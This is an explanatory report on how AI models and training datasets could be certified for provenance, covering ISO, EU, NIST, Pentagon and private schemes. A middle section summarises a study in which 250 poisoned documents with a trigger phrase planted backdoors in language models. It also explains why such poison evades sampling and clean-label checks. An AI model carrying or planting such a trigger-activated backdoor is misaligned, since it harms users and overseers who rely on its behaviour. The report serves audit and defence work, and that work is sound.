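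Buyers are least able to check claims about how a model was made. Cihon and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of hidden quality. One is a credence attribute, such as bias in a model that sorts insurance claims, which outsiders can detect only by collecting many of the model's decisions. A single customer may not have enough of them. The other is a Potemkin attribute, such as the way a product was made, which outsiders can't discover at all without information from inside. Most claims about training data and process are of this second kind. The claim that nobody has changed a file is not, since the insurer can compare hashes itself.

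Cost matters too. If a supplier has 200 customers, one audit on behalf of all of them is much cheaper than 200 inspections.

Auditors can see more because the supplier has to give them access to get the certificate. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certification body asks beforehand whether the supplier will withhold anything, giving source code and raw data as examples. If the certification body decides it can't audit properly without the material, the audit can't go ahead until it gets access. The auditors also have to keep what they learn confidential, so a supplier can show them a contract with a data broker that it wouldn't show a customer. None of this obliges the auditors to ask for the training logs, but they are in a far better position to ask than the insurer.

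The best reason to think this evidence bears on provenance is that a false account is hard to maintain when an auditor can choose what to examine. A supplier that invents a dataset's origin needs an invoice, an approval and an entry in the training log that all agree, and an engineer who will tell the same story. Honest mistakes should be even easier to find. In 2021, Cihon and colleagues considered documentation of training data and models the most mature area of AI evaluation, ahead of methods for judging fairness or safety.

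Older standards also provide evidence. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental management practices, and that companies with those practices performed better environmentally. They report similar evidence for the ISO 9000 quality standards. These are correlations, and some of the cited studies suggest that richer companies adopt standards more seriously, so part of the difference may have existed before certification. Cihon and colleagues also warn that a company can meet every criterion of a badly chosen standard without getting closer to its goal.

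The main reason to doubt that auditors report truthfully is that the supplier pays them. Defenders can answer that the system was designed to limit this conflict of interest. The people who carry out an audit don't decide on the certificate, the certification body can't earn consulting fees from the same client, and an accreditation body checks its work every year. A certification body also depends on its reputation with many clients, so it should lose more from one exposed false certificate than it gains from one fee, though this assumes that false certificates are exposed fairly often. Cihon and colleagues add that assessors should gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. They can do this through interviews and observation in Stage 2.

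Buyers can find everything they need to read a certificate correctly on the certificate itself or by asking. The certificate must state the scope unambiguously, the version of the statement of applicability, and the warning about labelling products. The certification body must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is still valid and what it covers. Some suppliers make this easier. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), for example, has a table showing which of its business products fall within its SOC 2 report and its two ISO certificates for security and privacy.

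Large customers can employ people to read all this. Sigman reports that Microsoft requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification from suppliers that use AI in high-risk ways. A smaller buyer like the insurer has to do more of the work itself. The certification body can't show the insurer the audit report without the supplier's written consent, so the insurer should ask the supplier for the report and the statement of applicability. It should then check whether the certificate's scope includes the team that trained the claims-sorting model.

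## What existing standards and laws require about models and datasets

The standard behind the certificate limits how useful it is, even if the scope includes the team that trained the claims-sorting model. This table lists the main standards, laws and private schemes as they stood in December 2026.

| Instrument | What it covers | Requirements or guidance | Who checks | What it asks about provenance | Status |
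|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | An organisation's information security | Requirements | Certification body | Management of suppliers; nothing specific to models | Current edition from 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Requirements | Certification body | A process for recording where data came from | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Attacks on AI systems | Guidance | Nobody | Advice on data and model poisoning | Published October 2026 |
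| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Quality of data for machine learning | Mostly guidance; one part on managing data quality has requirements | Nobody by default | Traceability, as one aspect of quality | Main parts published 2024–25 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Uses such as hiring and credit | Law | Usually the provider itself | Origin of training data; use of outside models | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
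| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Large models with many uses | Law | The EU's AI Office | Type and provenance of data; a public summary | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management under the AI Act | Requirements, voluntary | As for high-risk systems | Data management and supply chain | In legal effect since October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity under the AI Act | Draft requirements | As for high-risk systems | Measures against data and model poisoning | Draft |
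| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Products containing software | Law | Usually the manufacturer | A bill of materials for software | Main duties from December 2027 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Basic security of AI | Requirements, voluntary | Nobody by default | Sources of training data; hashes of models | Published |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Secure development of AI models | Guidance | Nobody | Tracking of data; checks on acquired models | Published 2024 |
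| NIST AI control overlays | Security controls for AI systems | Guidance, unless an agency adopts it | The agency using them | Builds on an existing provenance control | In development |
| US defence act, sections 1512 and 1513 | AI that the Pentagon uses or buys | Law ordering the Pentagon to write rules | Undecided | Supply-chain risks, including data poisoning | No framework public, it seems |
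| GSA draft clause | AI sold to US agencies | Draft contract terms | The agency | Development in the United States | Proposed March 2026; outcome unclear |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large AI developers | Law | Independent auditor | Mainly concerns safety, not origin | Audits start in 2028 |
| HITRUST AI certification | Security of a deployed AI system | Requirements | Outside assessor and HITRUST | Depends on the controls that apply | On sale |
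| Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI | Security of AI services | Requirements, voluntary | The supplier, or a certification body | Controls on data provenance and model integrity | Open to suppliers |

Many of these standards and laws require someone to record where data came from, but few require anyone else to verify the record. They focus much more on data than on models.

### What the ISO standards ask for

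ISO publishes its computing standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The best known for security, ISO/IEC 27001, has 93 controls, five of which concern suppliers and cloud services. An organisation that applies these five has to manage the risks of what it buys, put security terms into its contracts, and review its suppliers as their services change.

A companion document with more specific advice, ISO/IEC 27002, suggests tracing critical components to their origin and using hashes or signatures to confirm that they are genuine and unaltered. A company could easily apply this to model files, but the advice is optional and was written for ordinary technology. The insurer could hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and still load a stranger's compressed model without checking it, and an auditor who sampled only its carefully checked office software would find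 no fault.

ISO/IEC 42001 addresses provenance more directly. One of its 38 controls, "data provenance", requires an organisation to define and document a process for recording the provenance of the data in its AI systems, throughout the life of the data and the systems. Another control requires the organisation to document how it acquired and selected the data.

The organisation designs this process itself. If the insurer's supplier decides to record the data broker's name, the purchase date and the number of letters, and does so for every purchase, it has a process and follows it. Guidance at the back of the standard suggests a fuller record of who created, changed and validated the data, and when control of it passed from one party to another. It also says organisations should consider whether they need to verify the provenance, so a supplier could consider verification, decide against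 it, and keep its certificate.

No control deals specifically with where a model came from. A model from outside falls mainly under the control on suppliers, which requires a process to ensure that what the organisation obtains from them fits its own approach to responsible AI. This works reasonably well when there is a contract, but it is harder to apply to a model downloaded for free from a volunteer who has made no commitments and may not respond to questions.

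ISO/IEC (2026) published the newest of these standards, ISO/IEC 27090, on 14 October 2026 to help organisations understand, detect and mitigate security threats specific to AI. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model poisoning and model theft, with about a page of advice on each. The same commentary criticises it for largely disregarding accidents and insiders. This gap matters for provenance because the child abuse images in LAION-5B were probably included by accident, and the interns who corrupted one another's checkpoints were insiders.

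ISO/IEC 27090 contains only guidance, so nobody can be certified against it. A supplier that advertises itself as "aligned with ISO/IEC 27090" is making a self-declaration. The standard could still help the supplier choose sensible controls for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers the quality of data for machine learning. Part 2 defines measures such as accuracy, completeness, balance and traceability. Traceability is roughly the share of the data that has the records it should have. If 30,000 of the insurer's 40,000 letters had a record of who labelled them, that share would be 75%. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, which an auditor could in principle check.

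A poisoned dataset could still score well, because an attacker who added a few hundred doctored letters would have good reason to make them complete, consistent and properly logged.

**No ISO certificate available today attests the provenance of a particular model.** Certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 are about organisations, ISO/IEC 27090 supports no certificate, and the 5259 series is about data. A supplier that answers a question about a model's origin with an ISO certificate has answered a different question. (The non-profit Fairly Trained does certify something about individual models, namely that their developers had permission to use the training data, but its certificate has nothing to do with ISO.)

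### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The AI Act is more explicit than any ISO standard about what the record must contain. For high-risk systems, the provider must write technical documentation that describes where the training datasets came from, how it obtained, selected and labelled the data, and how it used or modified any pre-trained systems supplied by others. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name.

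High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. Sorting claims letters is probably not one of them, so the insurer's supplier may not have to provide any of this documentation. If the insurer instead built its own system to price health policies, it would be the provider and would have to explain where its model came from, even if it had downloaded a compressed copy from an unknown source.

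The act requires companies that supply components for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs. Anyone who releases a component to the public under a free and open-source licence is exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Someone who releases a dataset under such a licence therefore doesn't have to answer the insurer's questions.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Some biometric systems must be assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through those products' existing assessment, which often involves a notified body too.

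So in most cases the provider both writes the account of provenance and decides whether it is adequate. Authorities can demand the documentation later, and a provider that lied in it would risk a fine, but customers have no general right to see it.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. The law firm Cooley sets out the new dates:

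| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market when the rules start can stay there without new obligations as long as their design doesn't change significantly. Cooley explains that this exemption applies by type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the date can keep selling identical ones. Some systems with poor records will therefore be on sale legally for years. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

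The EU's rules for general-purpose models, the large models that others build on, have applied since August 2025. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A developer must document the type and provenance of its training data and how it curated that data, and must give a version of this documentation to companies that build on the model. It must also publish a summary of the training content.

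Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. Small companies mostly download exempt models, so the insurer would usually have only the public summary.

In the Commission's template for that summary, developers name the large public datasets they used and, for material collected from the web, the most heavily used 10% of domain names (smaller developers may list fewer). A reader could learn that a developer had collected text from a certain site, but not which pages. A few hundred poisoned pages could also be on a domain too small to be listed.

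### The European standards behind the act

The act describes what a provider must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each finished standard against the law and, if it matches, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't use it has to show compliance some other way.

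Almost all of these standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The lack of standards was one reason for the postponement. To reduce the delay, drafts can now skip the final vote if the public consultation goes well. Consultation comments would then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

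On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for its own institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how the EU's hurriedly drafted AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters because a listed standard largely settles what a vague phrase in the law means in practice.

One standard, EN 18286, is finished. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. The standard doesn't cover most of the act's requirements, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates somewhat when it says that the standard "changes everything".

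The October 2025 draft standard resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in form but has a narrower aim. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which reproduces part of the draft, defines quality as compliance with all the EU AI Act's requirements for providers. An annex in the draft maps its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to the ISO standard can reuse much of its work. The ISO certificate brings no presumption of compliance with the act, because the Commission has not listed the ISO standard.

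The draft's clause on data management took up less than a page, and its clause on the supply chain about two pages. That is enough space to require procedures but not to specify how good the evidence of a dataset's origin has to be. A separate standard on dataset quality and governance, prEN 18284, is supposed to cover data in detail. It is likely to matter most for provenance but is still in development.

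The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is further along. It went out for comment in May 2026 and is forecast to be published in January 2027, though the Commission would still have to review and list it. For both data poisoning and model poisoning, the draft has separate clauses on preventing an attack, detecting it, responding to it, repairing the damage and limiting the impact. It also requires tests of a system's resistance to poisoning. None of the ISO certificates has requirements this specific.

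If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the draft allows the provider to use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. The introduction states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack.

The draft's definition of cybersecurity also limits its scope, because it covers only resilience against malicious third parties. Third parties include a stranger who poisons web pages and a data broker's dishonest employee, but not the developer. A supplier that planted a backdoor in its own model would violate other parts of the law, but an assessor following the standard would have little reason to look for one.

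The draft also leaves out conventional cybersecurity, which other standards cover. This division is awkward because an assessor who looked only for attacks specific to AI could miss Mir2k's trojan, an ordinary Windows program attached to a model file.

No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models. As of October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested one. It instead points developers to a code of practice, which doesn't bring the same legal presumption as a harmonised standard would.

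### Ordinary software law and a European baseline

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products, whether or not they contain AI. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to take care when they use third-party components in a product and keep a machine-readable bill of materials covering at least the product's top-level dependencies. Most will assess their own products, though some important and critical categories need an outside assessment.

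This should help with the part of the supply chain that already has good tools, such as the thousands of software packages an AI system pulls in, but it will help less with the model. The act's bill of materials lists software components, and that duty doesn't require a manufacturer to list the data behind a model or the model's ancestors. The manufacturer also doesn't have to publish the list. The supporting standards are only starting to appear. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first to 18 November 2026.

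ETSI, a European standards body that began in telecommunications, has written a more useful document for the insurer. EN 304 223 sets basic security requirements for AI models and systems, and grew out of a voluntary British code of practice. It addresses provenance directly in several places:

- A developer that trains on public data must document where the data came from, how it obtained them and how it used them. The recommended minimum for web pages is the address and the time of collection.
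- Developers should release hashes of model components, so that others can check their copies.
- A company that uses a poorly documented model must be able to justify the choice, assess the risk and put other safeguards in place.

The document includes the first point because it assumes that developers will usually discover poisoning after training, if at all. A recorded address and time let them check whether they collected a page during the hours when somebody had tampered with it.

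The third point would also affect the insurer, which could still download a volunteer's compressed model with no stated parent, but someone would have to write down why. I suspect having to explain would deter a fair number of people from downloading such models.

EN 304 223 is voluntary, and the Commission has not listed it under the AI Act. A buyer could write it into a contract, but otherwise nobody checks whether a company that claims to follow it does so.

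### NIST's guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published more detailed advice about model provenance than any other government body. SP 800-218A, published in July 2024, adapts NIST's general guide on secure software development to AI. It is addressed to companies that produce models, companies that build systems from them, and organisations that buy those systems.

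It recommends that they analyse data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training, and that they verify the integrity, provenance and security of any existing model before using it. Producers should supply hashes or signatures for their models. They should also track the provenance of all training data "when known", and document which data have no known provenance.

That last request is a good one because people who must name a source for everything may make one up. Letting them answer "unknown" gives buyers a list of what to worry about. Few developers on Hugging Face name even a parent model, so honest lists would be long.

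SP 800-218A is guidance, so a supplier can ignore any of it, and there is no certificate for following it. It recommends practices but, unlike the SLSA levels for build records, doesn't grade the strength of the evidence. A supplier that typed its list of datasets from memory and one whose platform recorded them automatically could both say that they follow it.

NIST is also writing control overlays for AI. An overlay selects security controls from the agency's catalogue, SP 800-53, and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST proposed the AI overlays in August 2025 for uses such as fine-tuning a predictive model or running AI agents, and has been developing them in stages.

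These overlays could matter more than SP 800-218A, because US federal agencies have to select controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue and have them assessed. The catalogue already contains a provenance control, which requires an organisation to document, monitor and maintain the provenance of chosen systems, components and associated data. Applying it to model weights would not require a new law. An overlay would only have to specify that weights and training datasets count and what proof an assessor should accept.

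### The Pentagon's unfinished framework

Congress went further for the military in the defence act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025. Two sections of the act deal with AI security. Section 1512 requires the Pentagon to adopt a policy for securing the AI it uses. The policy must address model tampering, supply-chain attacks and malicious code in model files, among other threats (US Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025).

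The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys, which contractors would then have to follow. The framework must cover supply-chain risks "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks". Neither section uses the word "provenance", but the definition in section 1513 is unusually broad. It covers a system's source code, its weights, the methods and data used to develop it, and the software used to evaluate it. Applying this definition in full would mean asking contractors where their training data came from.

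The section also requires the Pentagon to make the rules proportionate to the risk, tailor them narrowly, and weigh their benefits against any slowdown in AI development. The strictest requirements are for the most capable systems and should give them protection similar to that of classified national security systems. Those provisions are mainly aimed at theft and tampering by skilled attackers, so a modest model that sorts letters for an army office might face little scrutiny.

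Congress wanted the Pentagon to build on what it already had, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect government information. CMMC has three levels, and according to SecurityWeek, the second is based on a NIST standard for sensitive but unclassified information. Contractors began with self-assessments in November 2025. From 10 November 2026, new contracts at the second level were to require an outside assessment.

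The Pentagon has suspended CMMC's outside assessments, blaming prohibitive costs and bureaucracy, especially for small businesses. Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* that self-assessments would continue. Six months earlier, in January 2026, Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* had predicted that the Pentagon was unlikely to abandon CMMC and would extend it to AI.

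Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026) gives the figures behind the decision. Secureframe sells compliance software, so it gains from interest in the programme. The Small Business Administration estimated that outside certification cost about $593,800, compared with $388,600 for a self-assessment. More than 120,000 small businesses were affected, and there were roughly 100 approved assessors. By March, 1,074 organisations held a second-level certificate.

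If about 100 assessors couldn't handle ordinary security checks against a settled list of requirements, it is hard to see who would examine AI suppliers' training pipelines, for which requirements don't exist yet and experts are scarcer.

The Cyber AB, which accredits the CMMC assessors and so has a stake in the matter, insists that there is no substitute for third-party verification and that self-assessment has already failed among defence contractors. Some cases support this view. In June 2026 the contractor LOGZONE paid $507,144 to settle allegations that it had falsely claimed to meet security requirements. Government assessors had given the company a score of −170 on a scale from −203 to 110, according to Secureframe. The case also shows that a self-assessment can have legal consequences when the customer is the US government, whereas an insurer can usually threaten less.

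A task force received about 1,100 responses on how to reform CMMC. It has since outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), published in late October.

The AI framework has no deadline. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Congress asked only for a status update, by 16 June 2026, and that CMMC took years to go from law to practice. Section 1512 required a report on the Pentagon's existing AI security by 31 August. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the framework, the update or the report. Elevate, a consultancy, still describes the framework as coming in its guide *AI Framework for CMMC*. If the framework arrives while outside assessments are suspended, contractors may end up vouching for their own training data.

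### Rules about the country of origin

Section 1532 of the same defence act is a much blunter provenance rule. It bans the Pentagon from using or buying certain AI, with case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists the banned systems: those from the Chinese company DeepSeek and its parent High Flyer, and those from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

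Freshfields expects that contractors and their subcontractors will have to certify that they comply. They would need to investigate who owns and funds the developer of every model they use, because the ban covers companies that High Flyer merely supports. The ban also covers successors to the banned models, and Freshfields thinks it could be hard to tell which models count as successors.

Derived models such as Composer 2, which an American company built on a Chinese base model, make accurate certification even harder. A contractor that buys a model with an undeclared parent could sign a false certificate in good faith. The statistical tests for shared origin would help here. There are fairly few banned model families and many of them are open, so a contractor could compare its model with each one.

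The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for most US agencies, proposed a wider rule in March 2026. Its draft clause would require American AI but doesn't define which systems qualify, so suppliers could be asked to certify a system's origin without an agreed definition of origin. GSA invited comments on the draft, and it is unclear whether any version will take effect.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

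Unlike most of these instruments, the Illinois law SB 315 makes independent audits compulsory. It was signed in July 2026 and requires large developers of the most advanced models to be audited every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first US state law to require such audits.

The law mainly concerns the safety of these models, much like the California and New York laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks. An auditor might examine training records as part of that work, but a clean audit wouldn't confirm that a list of datasets is accurate. The law also covers only a handful of companies, and the supplier with 30 AI staff and the volunteer who compresses models are both far too small to be covered.

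### Private schemes

Private organisations have moved faster than governments. HITRUST, an American company that began with security certification for health care, sells a security certificate for deployed AI systems. The certificate has 44 controls specific to AI, and HITRUST says an assessor must test every control that applies.

HITRUST presents this as the answer to a weakness of ISO/IEC 42001. It argues that two companies with the ISO certificate can have very different security, because the standard is broad and auditors check samples. HITRUST has an obvious reason to say so, since it sells the rival product, but the criticism is fair and fits what the ISO standard requires.

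The comparison is less informative about provenance, because HITRUST certifies that safeguards around a deployed system exist and work. An assessor can check who has access to the weights today and whether the company inspects models before using them. Neither check would reveal who trained the model two years ago in another company's data centre.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs a programme called STAR for AI. Its catalogue of 243 controls includes some on data provenance and model integrity. At the first level, a supplier answers a questionnaire about these controls, and the Alliance lists the answers in a public registry. The second level adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, with all the limits of that standard. The Alliance earns money from training and from corporate members, many of which sell cloud and AI services, so it benefits if buyers come to expect its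 label.

The questionnaire may be more useful to the insurer than the certificate. The certificate shows that auditors were satisfied with a management system, while the questionnaire contains the supplier's own answers to specific questions about its data and models. The insurer can compare these answers with the bill of materials, ask about anything vague, and write them into the contract so that a false answer is a breach.

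## How a dataset or a model could be certified

A certificate for the claims-sorting model itself would have to identify one exact model, state where it came from, and stop applying when somebody changes it. No certifier appears to offer such a certificate. Some of the necessary steps already exist, and the rest have only been proposed.

| Step | For a dataset | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the item with a signed list of hashes | Tools exist | Tools exist |
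| Record its history in standard fields | Exists; an open standard is in draft | Exists, in bills of materials |
| Have an outsider review the records | Exists for permission to use the data | Exists for permission to use the training data |
| Trace a sample back to its source | Researchers have done it for licences | Researchers have replayed samples of training |
| Issue a certificate for one exact version | Proposal | Proposal |
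| Set rules for changes and recalls | Proposal | Proposal |

### Fixing a dataset and recording its history

An owner can sign a dataset the same way as a model, using a manifest of hashes. "The dataset" then means exactly the files in that manifest. If the insurer's data broker adds 500 letters, the result is a new dataset, and its manifest should name the original dataset as its parent. The owner should sign before the auditor chooses which documents to inspect. Otherwise, the owner could replace a bad document after learning which ones were chosen.

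The US National Security Agency and its partners recommended much of this in May 2025. *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, summarises their guidance. Organisations should sign the original data and every revision, log changes in a ledger that nobody can edit afterwards, and require suppliers to certify formally that their data is "free from compromise". A broker can honestly certify which files it sold and that it knows of no tampering. To certify that there was no tampering, it would have to check every letter against the original, which few brokers will do.

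The manifest contains no history, but the Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large companies, has written standards for recording it. Its director said in Help Net Security's *Cross-industry standards for data provenance in AI* (2024) that experts from 19 companies, including IBM, Pfizer and Walmart, cut eight draft categories to three standards. These cover a dataset's origin, how it was made, and whether others may legally use it. More than 50 organisations helped test them.

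Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the basic provenance fields, including the issuer, the source, the dates, the method of creation, the licence, and where the data was processed and stored. The list has a unique identifier for the dataset but no hash. An identifier can stay the same when somebody edits the file, so a certificate would also need the manifest's hash.

IBM helped write the Data & Trust Alliance standards and then tested them on its own data. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) reports that reviews of new datasets became faster, but it gives no figure and says that other changes contributed. After the test, IBM sensibly proposed changing a draft question about whether the data was anonymised, because the answer depends on the legal definition. The new question would ask which privacy tools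 the supplier had used, which an engineer can answer correctly and an auditor can check.

OASIS, a standards body, is turning the Alliance's work into an open standard. Its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a first draft for comment until 12 June, and no final version seems to have followed. OASIS also wants to explore tools that validate these records automatically. Such a tool could catch an empty field or an impossible date, but it could not detect a broker's lie about where it got its letters.

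### What Fairly Trained checks

The closest thing to a working certifier of training data is Fairly Trained, which looks only at whether the developer had permission to use it. Under Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, all the data must fall into one of four groups:

- data that somebody with the necessary rights supplied for training, under a contract;
- data under an open licence that suits the use;
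- data in the public domain worldwide;
- data that the developer fully owns.

The developer must also have a robust process for checking suppliers' rights, and another for recording which data went into each training run. Any outside model it builds on, or uses to generate synthetic data, must meet the same requirements. This rule covers fine-tuning and distillation, so a developer can't get around it by having an uncertified model write the training text.

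The applicant answers questions in writing, and Fairly Trained reviews the answers, asks for more information if it needs to, and repeats the evaluation every year. The founder, Ed Newton-Rex, said in an early 2024 interview, Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, that "a lot of this is trust-based right now." Reviewers look at the data, licences and internal processes the applicant describes, but they don't inspect its systems. They have to trust that the list of data is complete and that staff followed the process.

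Newton-Rex thought this was adequate for the time being because companies that train without licences are open about it. Many of them say that copyright law permits what they do, and Fairly Trained excludes any model that relies on that defence. The argument is reasonable while few people have a motive to lie. But if large customers began to insist on the certificate, dishonest companies would have a reason to apply, and a written questionnaire would do little to stop them.

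The insurer's supplier would probably fail because, although it bought its letters under a contract, its base model presumably learned from web pages that nobody licensed. In the interview, Newton-Rex knew of no large language model that could qualify. In March 2024, Music Business Worldwide's *Non profit Fairly Trained certifies an AI large language model* reported the first to qualify, KL3M.

The certificate also doesn't show whether the training data was poisoned, since a contract can cover a doctored letter. The published requirements don't tie the certificate to a hash of the model, so a customer can't use it to check that a particular file is the model Fairly Trained reviewed.

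Another scheme, run by Fairwork, certifies how a company's sourcing affects workers throughout its AI supply chain, which could include those who label data. According to Fairwork's *Certification FAQs*, the certificate goes to the company, and the audit report stays confidential unless the company publishes it.

### Tracing a sample back to its source

A stricter auditor would pick documents at random from the signed manifest and trace each one to its source. For one of the broker's letters, this means finding the company that first received it and comparing its copy with the broker's. For a web page, the auditor needs the address and the time of collection, and preferably a copy in an independent archive, because the live page may have changed. For model-generated text, the auditor needs to know which model produced it and from what prompt.

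*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the largest exercise of this kind, traced the licences of 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections that developers use for fine-tuning. For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence listed on any website, then looked for the one its creators had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code. They classified the licence by what it allowed and, if there were several, applied the strictest terms.

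On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence. Of the Hugging Face licence labels that the team analysed, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the creators had chosen, often a more permissive one. The team's expert review cut the share of datasets without a known licence from over 72% to 30%. These figures are from 2023 and may have changed.

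Mahari and colleagues traced data back to its creators and then had to accept the creators' own statements. They point out that a licence depends on its author owning rights in the data, and someone who copied text from the web may not own any.

Sampling works very well against common faults. If 66% of licence labels are wrong, an auditor who checks three at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one error. Poisoning is much harder to detect this way because it affects so few documents.

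### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how few poisoned documents an attacker needs to compromise a language model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

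Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was supposed to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team tested each finished model by giving it ordinary passages with and without the trigger and comparing how unpredictable its continuations were.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Most people had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

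Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally.

The experiment used simple backdoors, such as making the model write gibberish or switch from English to German, and a subtler one might need more documents. Its largest models are small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that switched languages.

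### How many documents an auditor would have to read

Suppose a dataset contains N documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and an auditor reads n of them at random. Each poisoned document escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all 250 escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^250. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, this has to equal 0.05:

n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/250)) ≈ 0.012 × N

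The auditor has to read about 1.2% of the dataset, whatever its size.

| Documents in the dataset | Sample needed | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 (the broker's letters) | About 475 | 8 hours |
| 1 million | About 12,000 | 5 working weeks |
| 1 billion | About 12 million | 100 working years |

For the broker's letters, the check is entirely practical. For a large web dataset, it isn't something people could do by hand. (A billion documents of 1,000 tokens each would also be about four times as much text as the largest dataset in the experiment, so the figure of 250 is an extrapolation there.)

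A language model could instead read all billion documents, so the developer wouldn't need to sample. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, this would cost about $100,000, which a large developer can easily afford.

A person or program checking a dataset must still recognise a bad document. Several hundred random tokens are easy to notice, but a claims letter with a slightly odd phrase and the label "pay" looks like any other. Researchers call an attack "clean label" if the poisoned data has to pass a human check that the labels are correct, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) classifies published attacks by whether they meet this condition.

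Tracing can catch some poison that nobody would recognise. If a dishonest employee at the broker inserted the phrase into real letters, the copies held by the companies that received them won't contain it, and the auditor will see the difference without knowing what the phrase is for. Tracing fails if the attacker wrote the original, because a poisoned page from the attacker's own website will match its source.

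Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) points out that access controls and encryption don't stop poisoning either, and that developers need to filter the data itself. A dataset certificate should therefore state how many documents the auditor traced, which filters the developer ran over the rest, and what those filters looked for. A buyer couldn't learn any of this from a high traceability score under ISO/IEC 5259.

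### What a model certificate would say

A model certificate should contain the hash of the model's signed manifest, so that anyone can check whether it applies to their copy. It should then take the five provenance claims one at a time and give the evidence for each. A certificate for the insurer's model might read like this (the details are invented):

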